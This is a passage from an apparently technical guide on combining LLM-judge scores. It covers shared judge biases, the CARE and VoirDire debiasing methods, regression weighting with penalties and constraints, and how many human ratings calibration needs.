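Models newer than Kohli's judges have the same problem. Li and colleagues ran 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the three language-inference datasets Kohli used. By Kohli's measure, the 32 models together had slightly fewer effective votes than Kohli's nine judges.

Li and colleagues argue that the effective size of a panel depends on what the panel is for, and they calculated it in three ways:

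| What the measure uses | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each judge matches the majority label | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| How close the panel's vote shares are to people's | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How varied the judges' departures from people's shares are | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Suppose 60% of people chose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. The first measure counts picking the second label and picking the third as the same error, although judges who do so disagree with each other and three times as many people chose the second label. The second measure distinguishes these errors. It is the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would come as close to the full set of 100 human labels as the 32 judges' votes do.

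The third measure is the number of people whose departures from the human vote shares would be as varied as the judges' departures. It doesn't account for how large the judges' departures are or whether they cancel out when averaged. Li and colleagues constructed a four-judge example in which variety rises by 14% while the squared error of the panel's vote shares rises by 25%. The second measure is the most relevant of the three to averaging because it measures the error of the average.

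By that measure, 32 judges are equivalent to between two and four people, and more judges would add little. Li and colleagues calculated that if further judges resembled the existing ones, an unlimited panel would be equivalent to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three datasets, and the 32 judges had already reached at least 94% of those values. Averaging left between 34% and 44% of the item-to-item variation in the judges' departures, compared with the 3% it would leave if the departures were uncorrelated. A different panel of 32 judges, which labelled whether online comments were toxic, was equivalent to only about 1.5 people.

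Choosing which judges to put on a small panel mattered more than adding judges to a large one. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every replacement of one or two of them. On all four datasets and at both panel sizes, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy and variety. When they chose the swap that most increased variety without losing accuracy, variety rose by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. When they chose the swap that most increased accuracy, accuracy rose by 0.7–2.7 points. Strong judges that make the same mistakes are partly redundant, so a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can be more useful.

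Some of that gain is probably luck, because Li and colleagues picked the best of several thousand candidate panels and measured it on the same items. The replacement judge also can't be too weak. In the running example, replacing B with C would lower the two-judge mean's validity from 0.624 to 0.581, even though C's errors are almost unrelated to A's. Finding a good swap requires human labels, so it isn't an option for someone who averages to avoid collecting them.

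### A bias that every judge shares

An error correlation doesn't identify what the judges are getting wrong. One possible cause is a feature of the text that raises every judge's score without making the text better, such as length or fancy formatting. Let $q$ be an item's quality and $c$ its length, both standardised. Judge $j$'s score can then be written as

$$s_j = a_j q + b_j c + e_j,$$

where $a_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to quality, $b_j$ is how strongly it responds to length, and $e_j$ is its own noise. Averaging many judges shrinks the noise towards zero, but the length term only shrinks if some judges like length and others dislike it. If they all like it, the mean likes it too.

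In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured this using answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to add either emojis and formatting or a fake citation. The formatting changed a panel's average score by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and the fake citation changed it by 0.33, so averaging did not remove either effect. In another dataset, where small models scored conference papers, they found a hidden factor in the judges' scores that correlated 0.49 with text length, though they don't claim that length caused it.

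It is tempting to look for such a bias in the scores themselves, but the scores may not contain the answer. Suppose two judges' scores are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Here are two explanations:

- Both judges respond equally to quality, but one likes length and the other dislikes it by the same amount. Their scores are $(q+c)/\sqrt2$ and $(q-c)/\sqrt2$. Length cancels in the mean, which tracks quality perfectly.
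- The first judge responds only to quality and the second only to length, so their scores are $q$ and $c$. The mean correlates just 0.71 with quality, and the second judge should get no weight.

If quality and length are independent and normally distributed, both explanations produce the same distribution of scores, so scoring more items would not help tell them apart. Shin and Sala (2026) proved the general version in *VoirDire*. They write the vector of judges' scores as $x = uq + vc$, where $q$ is quality, $c$ is the unwanted feature, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors that give the judges' responses to each. The covariance matrix of the scores is $uu^\top + vv^\top$, which stays the same if $u$ and $v$ rotate together by any angle in their plane. For normally distributed scores with a mean of zero, the covariance matrix determines the whole distribution, so we can't tell from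 the scores which direction is quality.

The theorem covers the case where quality and the unwanted feature affect the panel equally. If one has a stronger effect, the scores are enough to find the two directions if these are perpendicular, but not to tell which one is quality. In both cases, identifying quality requires something besides the scores, such as an assumption, an experiment on the judges or a set of human ratings.

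### Removing shared bias with CARE and VoirDire

In CARE-SVD, one version of CARE, Zhao and colleagues start with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows which pairs of judges remain related when you hold all the other judges' scores fixed. They split this matrix into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other represents a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges at once. They assume the strongest hidden factor is quality, treat the rest as biases, and weight each judge by its connection to the quality factor. A second version, CARE-Tensor, is for categories and preferences and uses relationships among three groups of judges at a time.

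If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the strongest factor will be length, and CARE will weight the judges by that factor instead of by quality. When there is reason to doubt that the strongest factor is quality, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor.

VoirDire uses an experiment in which Shin and Sala change a surface feature of some items while trying to keep the quality the same. For example, they shorten a review, reformat it or swap the order of two answers. The same judges score both versions. Subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels the quality term, leaving the judges' response to the change, plus noise.

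For each pair, let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes in the judges' scores. The average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over all pairs is a matrix $G$, which records how strongly the judges react and which of them react together. Shin and Sala then adjust the original scores $x$ to

$$\tilde x = x - \alpha\,\frac{Gx}{\lambda_{\max}(G)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(G)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$ and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This shrinks the scores most in the directions that reacted most to the changes. Finally, they choose the weights $w$ that maximise

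$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top \tilde x)}{w^\top G w + \gamma' \lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator raises the ratio when the combined score varies between items, and the first term of the denominator lowers it when surface changes alter the score. The constant $\gamma'$ limits how much small differences in $G$ can change the weights.

Shin and Sala compared the methods on six datasets of human scores, using 11 small judges. The table gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

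| Dataset and scale | Averaging | CARE-SVD | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 1–5 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| SummEval summaries, 1–5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Summarize from Feedback, 1–7 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| HelpSteer2 answers, 0–4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ASSET simplified sentences, 0–100 | 33.7 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Review-5K conference papers, 1–10 | 2.48 | 1.96 | 1.86 |

VoirDire had the lowest error every time, but it beat averaging by anywhere from about 3% on HelpSteer2 to 53% on Yelp. On six further datasets of categories and preferences, with 20 judges, it was 1.1 to 9.5 points more accurate than averaging. CARE-SVD was slightly more accurate than VoirDire on one of the six, Civil Comments (74.7% against 73.9%).

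CARE's results are less consistent. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, CARE-SVD beat averaging on all six scoring datasets, reducing error by an average of 17%. But it did worse than averaging on three of six classification and preference datasets. One of the three was SHP, a dataset of human preferences between answers, where its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for averaging. CARE-Tensor beat averaging on all six classification and preference datasets.

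The large gains on Yelp, ASSET and Review-5K are hard to interpret because these comparisons use a raw average. Absolute error is as sensitive to scale as squared error, so some of the gain may come from a better scale. Plain averaging of VoirDire's adjusted scores can also increase the error, which rose from 1.09 to 1.61 on Yelp.

The rewritten answers give more direct evidence about bias. Added formatting changed the combined score by 0.51 points under averaging and 0.30 under VoirDire, while fake citations changed it by 0.33 and 0.23. VoirDire reduced the bias but didn't remove it, even though Shin and Sala had fitted the method to the same kinds of rewriting. They report changes of 0.42 and 0.29 for CARE, but Zhao and colleagues had reported 0.38 and 0.23, so VoirDire's advantage over CARE may be small.

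Both methods used human labels in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset and used the labels in that portion to tune CARE. Shin and Sala used labelled validation items to choose VoirDire's settings and to select kinds of rewriting from as many as 53 candidates. These items made up 10% of each scoring dataset and 15% of each of the others. For Yelp, 10% is about 500 reviews, as many rated examples as Bologna and colleagues used to fit a regression. Shin and Sala also chose one configuration by its average performance over five random splits, so an item used to choose the settings in one split could be a test item in another.

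VoirDire's advantage over averaging comes partly from the labels. Someone with 500 labels could instead fit a regression to them. Shin and Sala didn't compare VoirDire with a regression fitted to human ratings, so their results don't show whether rewriting the items is a better use of the effort.

### What a regression can subtract

Fitting a regression doesn't require a theory about which hidden factor is quality, because the human ratings provide that information. In the example of two uncorrelated judges, the human ratings would correlate equally with both judges under the first explanation, but with only one under the second.

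Whether a regression can remove a shared bias depends on whether the judges share it equally. Suppose one judge's score is $q + 0.5c$ and another's is $q + c$, so both like length but the second likes it twice as much. The mean is $q + 0.75c$, which correlates 0.80 with quality if quality and length are uncorrelated. But twice the first score minus the second is

$$2(q + 0.5c) - (q + c) = q,$$

and length has gone. With enough ratings, a regression would find these weights, including the negative one.

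Real scores also contain noise, and subtracting one judge's scores from another's amplifies it. If each judge's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, this combination has a noise variance of $5\sigma^2$, ten times that of the mean. A regression balances reducing bias against amplifying noise. When $\sigma^2$ reaches 0.25 in this example, the best weight on the second judge is zero, so the regression no longer uses that judge to cancel the first one's bias.

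If both judges' scores are $q + 0.5c$, any weighted sum of them equals $(w_1 + w_2)(q + 0.5c)$, so the weights can change the size of the score but not how much length counts relative to quality. The sum's correlation with quality is at most $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$, however many such judges there are and however many ratings the regression has. Weights also can't change the balance between length and quality for any other ratio $b_j/a_j$ that is the same for every judge. The regression's constant doesn't help either, because it shifts every score equally, while a preference for length affects some items more than others.

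The regression can correct a bias the judges share if someone correctly guesses which feature causes it. Length, for example, is easy to measure and can be added as a predictor alongside the judges' scores. If the judges reward length more than people do, its fitted weight will tend to be negative, and the regression will subtract the excess. Like VoirDire's rewrites, this requires a guess about the source of the bias, but it requires no rewriting and no extra calls to the judges.

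People may like long answers too. If so, part of the judges' preference for length helps predict human ratings, and a regression will keep that part. Removing it would make the scores less sensitive to length but also reduce their agreement with human ratings.

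## Fitting a linear regression to the judges' scores

Fitting a regression to the judges' scores takes a few lines of code in any statistics package, but keeping the test set out of the data used for fitting needs the most care.

### The procedure

1. Assemble the score matrix, with a row for each item, a column for each judge and a final column for the human rating. If several people rated an item, use their mean. Least squares can't use a row with a gap, so drop the row or fill the gap with that judge's mean. Then divide the rows into a calibration set and a test set, keeping related outputs (such as all the summaries of one article) on the same side.
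2. Standardise each judge's scores, using means and standard deviations from the calibration set only. Apply those same numbers to the test set later.
3. Fit least squares with an intercept. If $z_{ik}$ is judge $k$'s standardised score on item $i$ and $y_i$ is the human rating, find the constant $b_0$ and weights $w_k$ that minimise
$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - b_0 - \sum_k w_k z_{ik}\Big)^2.$$
4. Choose a ridge penalty by cross-validation. Ridge regression adds $\lambda \sum_k w_k^2$ to the sum above, which makes large weights costly. Divide the calibration set into five parts, fit on four of them with a candidate value of $\lambda$, and measure the squared error on the fifth. Do this for each part in turn and for a range of values that includes zero. Keep the value with the lowest average error and refit on the whole calibration set.
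5. Freeze everything: the means, standard deviations, constant and weights, and also the judges' prompts and model versions, since a new version may score differently.
6. Test once. On the same test items, measure the agreement of the regression, the standardised mean and the best single judge, picking that judge by its agreement on the calibration set.

With few items, the result of step 4 depends heavily on how the items are split. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) fitted penalised regressions to judges' scores of counselling sessions, with only 53 to 85 sessions in each collection. A single five-part split gave unstable correlations, so the study averaged over 20 random splits. On collections left out of the fitting, its combination of four judges had an average Spearman correlation of 0.523 with expert ratings,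 against 0.448 for the best single judge. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of fitted weights from the benefit of having four judges.

Statisticians call a second model fitted to other models' predictions "stacking". The first models have usually been trained on the same outcomes, and *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) explains that fitting the weights to that training data would put all the weight on the most complex model. Leo Breiman, who developed stacked regressions in 1996, therefore fitted the weights to cross-validated predictions. A prompted LLM judge hasn't been trained on the calibration ratings, so its scores can go straight into the regression, unless its prompt contains rated examples from the calibration set or someone revised the prompt until the scores agreed with those ratings.

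### The weights in the running example

If the human ratings are standardised too, the least-squares weights depend only on the validities and the inter-judge correlations. For judges A, B and C, they solve

$$\begin{aligned}
w_A + 0.70\,w_B + 0.20\,w_C &= 0.60\\
0.70\,w_A + w_B + 0.20\,w_C &= 0.55\\
0.20\,w_A + 0.20\,w_B + w_C &= 0.30.
\end{aligned}$$

Each line states that the combined score must covary with one judge exactly as much as the human ratings do. If it didn't, changing that judge's weight would reduce the error. The solution is $w_A = 0.401$, $w_B = 0.235$ and $w_C = 0.173$. The squared correlation between the combination and the human ratings is the sum of each weight times that judge's validity:

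$$0.401(0.60) + 0.235(0.55) + 0.173(0.30) = 0.422.$$

The regression's correlation with the human ratings is therefore 0.649, compared with 0.60 for judge A alone and 0.636 for the mean of all three judges. Averaging gets about three quarters of the improvement over A without using any human ratings. Fitting the weights to human ratings adds another 0.013, but only if there are enough ratings to estimate the weights well.

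### Better scale or better order

A regression can correct the scale of the combined score and change the order of the items. It can change the order only if it weights the judges unequally or uses inputs that the mean lacks, such as each judge's sub-scores.

With one judge, only the scale can change. The prediction is $\hat y = b_0 + b_1 s$, so for any two items,

$$\hat y_i - \hat y_j = b_1(s_i - s_j).$$

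If $b_1$ is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the regression orders every pair of items as the judge did and Kendall's tau doesn't change. In the earlier example of five answers, lowering a judge's scores by a point raised its squared error from 0.30 to 1.30, and dividing them by 5 raised it to 7.15. A regression brings both errors back to 0.30, with a constant of 1 in the first case and a slope of 5 in the second, and leaves tau at 0.80.

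*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. It tested 17 ways of mapping a single judge's scores to human ratings, using four judges and five datasets. Fourteen improved significantly on the raw scores, but the median Spearman correlation stayed at 0.494 and the median Kendall's tau at 0.450. A mapping that never decreases can change these rank correlations only by creating ties.

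A regression with the panel's mean as its only predictor can correct the mean's scale in the same way. It fits two numbers, however many judges there are. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the best possible shift and stretch leaves a squared error of $1 - r^2$, which is 0.596 for the mean in the running example and 0.578 for the three-weight regression. If the mean were also a point too strict, its error would be 1.596. The full regression would cut that by 64%, but nearly all of the reduction would come from the constant rather than the learned weights.

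Sprejer and colleagues ran an experiment that roughly separates the two gains. Ten judges each scored a different aspect of 2,000 answers. The average of their scores, stretched to a 0–10 scale by a fixed rule, explained 49.8% of the variance in the target ratings. Linear baselines, which put either the average or the best judge through a one-predictor regression, reached 54.4%. A model that learned a separate curve for each judge reached 57.5%, and a small neural network over all ten reached 57.8%. More than half of the gain over averaging could therefore be obtained by correcting the scale. But the target ratings came from Llama 3.1 405B imitating 14 kinds of people, so the experiment is better evidence about how the gains divide than about agreement with real raters.

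### When a judge gets a negative weight

Replace B and C with a judge D, whose validity is 0.30 and whose scores correlate 0.70 with A's. For two judges, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho r_2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho r_1}{1-\rho^2},$$

so A gets $0.39/0.51 = 0.76$ and D gets $-0.12/0.51 = -0.24$. The regression has a correlation of 0.623 with human ratings. A alone has 0.60, and the mean of A and D has only 0.488.

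Although D gives higher scores to better answers, subtracting some of its score removes part of A's error, because the two judges' errors correlate at 0.68. This is much as subtracting one judge's score from another's cancelled their shared bias toward longer answers.

Under the formula, the weaker judge's weight is negative if $r_2/r_1 < \rho$. D has half of A's validity and correlates with A at 0.70, so its weight is negative. B has the same correlation with A but 92% of A's validity, so its weight is positive when paired with A.

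Forecasters and physicists have a matching rule for combining estimates with weights that must sum to one. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), the less accurate of two forecasts gets a negative weight once the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which is about combining physical measurements, warns that the correlation must be known accurately in this situation.

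The same warning applies to judges. Suppose the correlation between A and D is 0.70 on the calibration set but falls to 0.40 on later items, perhaps because a different model wrote them, while both judges' validities stay the same. If the correlation had stayed at 0.70, the negative weight would have improved agreement with human ratings by 0.023 over using A alone. After the fall, the frozen weights give a correlation of 0.551 with human ratings, which is worse than using A alone.

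### Penalties and constraints

Judges' scores tend to correlate strongly, so freely fitted weights can be large and erratic. Several variants of the regression restrain the weights. The table shows each variant applied to the running example and to the pair A and D, assuming the correlations are known exactly.

| Method | Weights for A, B, C | Correlation with people | Weights for A, D | Correlation with people |
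|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | equal | 0.636 | equal | 0.488 |
| Least squares | 0.40, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.649 | 0.76, −0.24 | 0.623 |
| Ridge, $\lambda$ = number of items | 0.22, 0.19, 0.11 | 0.648 | 0.28, 0.05 | 0.577 |
| No negative weights | 0.40, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.649 | 0.60, 0 | 0.600 |
| Weights sum to one | 0.45, 0.29, 0.26 | 0.648 | 1, 0 | 0.600 |
| Halfway to equal weights | 0.34, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.646 | 0.51, 0.01 | 0.597 |

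Least squares necessarily performs best here because nothing has to be estimated. With real labels, restraining the weights makes them steadier but gives up some of that ideal performance. On the ordinary panel of A, B and C, the loss is almost zero, so the restraints are a worthwhile safeguard. On the pair, they remove the negative weight and the gain it brings.

Ridge pulls the weights towards zero, though it is often described as pulling them together. As the penalty grows, the ratios of the weights approach the ratios of the validities. In the running example, a very heavy penalty gives weights in the proportions 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.30, with a correlation of 0.647. Heavy ridge effectively weights each judge by its own agreement with people and ignores the correlations between judges, which is reasonable when there are too few labels to estimate them. It does badly on A and D because the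 correlation between them matters most there.

Shrinking towards equal weights needs a different penalty, $\lambda\sum_k (w_k - \bar w)^2$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the weights. With a heavy penalty, the prediction becomes the mean of the standardised scores, shifted and stretched to fit the human ratings. This variant suits someone who already trusts the mean and wants labels to move the weights only if the evidence is strong. Forecasters have good reason to trust the mean, because simple averages tend to match or beat weights that should be optimal. They call this the "forecast combination puzzle". According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of this research, a common explanation is that the possible gain from better weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them.

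Breiman first tried ridge-style limits on the weights, then settled on forbidding negative weights, which seemed to perform best. He found that also making the weights sum to one had little effect. With both constraints, the combined prediction always lies between the lowest and highest individual predictions. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) later found that forbidding negative weights wasn't necessary for accuracy when predicting categories, though the weights were harder to interpret without that constraint.

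Forbidding negative weights works much like shrinkage. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) points to a result about forecasts that are right on average. If the weights must sum to one, forbidding negative weights gives the same answer as allowing them after lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances for the forecasts that would otherwise have received negative weights. This helps if the high correlations were partly due to chance in the sample, and hurts if they were real.

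Weights that sum to one make more sense for economic forecasts than for LLM judges. Zou and colleagues show that this condition keeps the combination unbiased only if each forecast is unbiased, whereas an intercept corrects the average error whether or not the forecasts are biased. LLM judges are often a point or more too harsh. Even if they were unbiased, there would be no reason for standardised weights to sum to one. In the running example they sum to 0.81, and forcing the sum to 1 raises the squared error from 0.578 to 0.599 because the predictions become too spread out.

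The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets some of them to exactly zero. *Ensembles of Models*, a textbook chapter on blending predictions, recommends it partly because it can remove candidate models and partly because their predictions tend to be highly correlated. The counselling study used the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. With three or four judges, there is little to remove, and the lasso may choose almost arbitrarily between two nearly interchangeable judges.

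### An isotonic map afterwards

A straight line may not fit the relationship between the combined score and human ratings, for example if the judges score all decent items near the top of their scale. Isotonic calibration replaces the line with a fitted curve that never goes down. It sorts the human ratings by the items' combined scores. Wherever a rating is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it continues merging until the sequence never falls. For example, ratings of 2, 4, 3 and 5 become 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.

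The merging creates ties, as in the middle of that sequence, which can slightly change rank correlations. The map should be fitted to cross-validated predictions or to separate items, because the combined score overfits the items used to calibrate it.

Applying isotonic calibration to each judge's scores before combining them can change the order of the combined scores. Calibration preserves each judge's own ordering, but it can reshape one judge's scale more than another's, which changes how much each judge counts when they disagree. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) calibrated each judge this way to correct those that scored consistently above or below people, then combined their scores with a model built from decision trees.

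Every variant of the regression also narrows the spread of the scores. The best linear prediction has a standard deviation equal to that of the human ratings multiplied by its correlation with them. If ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, people give about 16% of answers a score above 4. Predictions with a correlation of 0.649 would put only about 6% above 4, so anyone using them to count excellent answers would count too few.

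Quantile matching, which Subasic and colleagues favour, avoids this by giving each score the human rating at the same percentile. For example, a score higher than 84% of the judge's scores becomes a rating higher than 84% of the human ratings. This restores the spread, but in this example it would raise the squared error from 0.58 to 0.70. The better choice depends on whether the scores are meant to estimate the quality of single answers or the distribution of quality across many.

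### Why a weight is not a grade for the judge

A judge's weight measures what its scores add to a prediction that already uses the other judges. Its validity measures how well it does alone. When judges are highly correlated, the two can be far apart. For two judges,

$$w_1 + w_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{1+\rho}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{1-\rho}.$$

The sum of the weights is stable, but the difference between them is the difference in validity divided by $1-\rho$. If A and B correlated at 0.90, a gap of 0.05 in validity would become a gap of 0.50 in weight, with A getting 0.55 and B getting 0.05. A reader might conclude from these weights that B is useless, although it agrees with people almost as well as A does. If B's validity came out at 0.53 instead of 0.55, its weight would be negative.

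Sampling error makes this worse. With the actual correlation of 0.70 and a calibration set of 100 items, B would get a larger weight than A by chance about one time in five. This does little harm to the predictions, because of the flat maximum that Dawes described, but it makes any ranking of judges by their weights much less reliable.

A judge can get a large weight even if its scores are unrelated to human ratings. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines as a variable that has no statistical association with the target but still affects the best prediction. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which one input is signal plus disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first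 recovers the signal perfectly. The weights are 1 and −1, so the inputs look equally important even though the second contains no signal. A less extreme example is a judge that is uncorrelated with human ratings but has a correlation of 0.50 with A. It gets a weight of −0.40, A's weight rises to 0.80, and the combination's correlation with human ratings is 0.693, compared with 0.60 for A alone.

Sprejer and colleagues found that their harmlessness judge contributed little to predicting preferences, and they called this concerning for safety-critical uses. The contribution would also be small if few of the 2,000 answers were harmful or if the simulated raters gave more weight to other things, so it doesn't show that the judge was bad at recognising harm. Reporting each judge's validity on the test set allows readers to compare judges. Refitting the regression without a judge shows how much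 agreement falls, and therefore what that judge adds.

### Whether to drop weak judges first

A judge with low validity can still improve the regression, so keeping only the judges with the highest validity can discard useful ones. In the running example, C has half of A's validity, but regressions on A and B and on A and C both reach 0.627, so C is as useful as B when combined with A. A regression on all three reaches 0.649. Low validity matters more in averaging, where the mean of A and B reaches 0.624 and the mean of A and C only 0.581.

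Adding a judge can make a fitted linear combination worse, because each judge adds a weight to estimate. If the best weights were known, an extra judge could never make the combination worse, because its weight could be zero. Zhu and colleagues describe panel design as an accounting problem in which every extra judge may add information but also uses up labels, both for fitting and for choosing among candidate panels.

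The fullest argument for keeping everyone comes from Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. Li's method isn't a least-squares regression, and it predicts which of two answers is correct instead of a rating. It is a vote weighted by reliability. If a judge was right on $c$ calibration pairs and wrong on $m$, its vote has the weight

$$\log\frac{c+1}{m+1}.$$

A judge that was right on 80 pairs out of 100 gets a weight of 1.35, one that was right on 60 gets 0.40, and one that was right on 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts for the other answer. The sum of the weighted votes gives a probability. A second step, called beta calibration, uses the labels to fit a three-parameter curve that corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too close to 50%.

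Li used half of each benchmark for calibration and half for evaluation, and compared the full panel with the five judges that were most accurate on the calibration pairs. Li measured log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.693.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log-loss, full panel | Log-loss, top five |
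|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also did better at every label budget Li tried, starting from 20. On RewardBench, it reached a log-loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five judges needed more than 300. Most of the improvement came suddenly, as on JudgeBench, where the full panel's log-loss fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. Li attributes this drop to having enough labels to estimate the calibration curve's three parameters.

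Adding judges did not always help. On LLMBar, the ten most accurate judges did very slightly better than all 53, including two that were right less than half the time. One judge on LLMBar gave a readable verdict for only 54% of pairs. On RewardBench 2, adding four judges with some missing verdicts to the 174 made the result slightly worse, although the same four helped when Li estimated the weights by the Dawid–Skene method.

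These log-losses are implausibly low. A log-loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 98%. Before the calibration step, the full panel's weighted vote was right on only 74% of JudgeBench pairs, and a majority vote was right on 70%. After calibration, Li reports an accuracy of about 100% for both. The calibration step uses only the combined score, so it could correct nearly all of the panel's errors only if a different cut-off on that score separated the pairs almost perfectly, or if nearly all the labels were the same.

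The second explanation is much more likely. For the judges that Li added to the benchmarks, the analysis scores a verdict by whether it matches the correct side. If the data record "correct" as 1 throughout, every label is 1, and a calibrator can learn to predict 1 regardless of the votes. That would also explain why a more flexible combiner reached the lowest log-loss the set-up allowed on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration set, but that would not help on pairs outside the set. If every label is 1, the comparison measures how quickly each panel's calibrator learns a constant answer, and it doesn't support keeping weak judges.

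In Li's results before calibration, keeping only the top five judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3% on JudgeBench and from 93.6% to 95.9% on RewardBench. But the weighted vote assumes that the judges err independently, so a large group of similar, mediocre judges can outvote a few good ones. A least-squares regression accounts for correlations between judges, so weak judges should do less harm if there are enough labels to estimate those correlations.

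Some judges are worth removing regardless of their validity. A judge that gives every item the same score can't contribute, and one that often returns unreadable output leaves missing scores that have to be filled in. Li suggests reviewing any judge with fewer than 90% readable verdicts and removing it at around 70% or below. If the choice of judges depends on the human ratings, that choice should be repeated in every round of cross-validation, using only the four parts available for fitting. Otherwise the fifth part will have already influenced which judges are in the regression, and the error measured on it will look too low.

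## How many human ratings the regression needs, and from where

In the running example, the best possible regression weights raise the correlation with human ratings from the mean's 0.636 to 0.649. In practice, the weights must be estimated from a calibration set, and if the set is small, sampling error lowers the correlation by more than the best weights would raise it. The break-even size is the number of human-rated items at which the fitted regression and the mean do equally well on new items.

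### The break-even formula

Suppose the calibration set is a random sample of $n$ items from the population that later items will come from, and the judges' scores and human ratings are jointly normal. Let $\sigma^2$ be the squared error that remains with the best possible weights. Fitting a regression on $K$ judges adds two kinds of error. The constant is slightly wrong, which adds $\sigma^2/n$ on average. The weights are wrong too, which adds $\sigma^2(1+1/n)K/(n-K-2)$. The total is

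$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-K-2}.$$

The mean should get the same chance to correct its scale, so the fair opponent is the rescaled mean, a regression whose only predictor is the panel's mean. Its expected error follows from the same formula with $K = 1$ and with its own remaining error, $\sigma_a^2$, in place of $\sigma^2$. The middle factor is the same for both methods, so they tie when

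$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-K-2} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n-3}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n = \frac{\sigma_a^2(K+2) - 3\sigma^2}{\sigma_a^2-\sigma^2}.$$

In the running example, $\sigma^2 = 0.578$, $\sigma_a^2 = 0.596$ and $K = 3$, so $n$ is about 72. The table shows the expected squared error on new items for calibration sets of different sizes.

| Calibration items | 30 | 72 | 144 | 500 | Unlimited |
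|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on three judges | 0.669 | 0.613 | 0.595 | 0.583 | 0.578 |
| Rescaled mean | 0.638 | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.596 |

With the break-even number of 72 cases, the regression does no better than the rescaled mean, and the ratings would cost about $2,900 at the $40 a case that Bassett and colleagues estimated for specialists. With twice the break-even number, the regression achieves about half of the possible gain, and with four times, about three quarters.

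The formula is easier to use in terms of $R^2$:

$$n = 3 + \frac{(K-1)(1-R^2_{\text{mean}})}{R^2_{\text{regression}} - R^2_{\text{mean}}}.$$

Without the 3, the number of ratings needed is roughly the number of extra weights, $K-1$, times the share of variance left unexplained, divided by the gain in $R^2$. The next table applies the full formula to a mean with an $R^2$ of 0.40 (a correlation of 0.63).

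| Gain in $R^2$ from the best weights | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the best weights | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Break-even, 3 judges | 123 | 63 | 27 | 15 |
| Break-even, 7 judges | 363 | 183 | 75 | 39 |
| Break-even, 20 judges | 1,143 | 573 | 231 | 117 |

$K$ counts columns of scores, so three judges who each return four sub-scores make a 12-predictor regression. Ridge regression somewhat reduces the number of human ratings needed. Real scores have ties and skew, so the formula is a guide to the order of magnitude.

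The rule of thumb also works for correlations. An error in the overall size of the weights doesn't affect a correlation, so only errors in the $K-1$ ratios between them matter. In the running example, the break-even is then about 67 items.

The number of rated items the regression needs depends heavily on what it is compared with. An uncorrected mean that is one point too strict has a squared error of 1.596, and the three-judge regression beats it with 8 rated items. The rescaled mean needs only 4 to beat it. The regression breaks even with judge A alone, rescaled, at 24 items. It also needs fewer items to beat the mean when the panel is poor. For the pair A and D, where D is weak and shares A's errors, the regression overtakes the mean at about 8 items but needs about 26 to beat A.

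### Noisy ratings and an unknown gain

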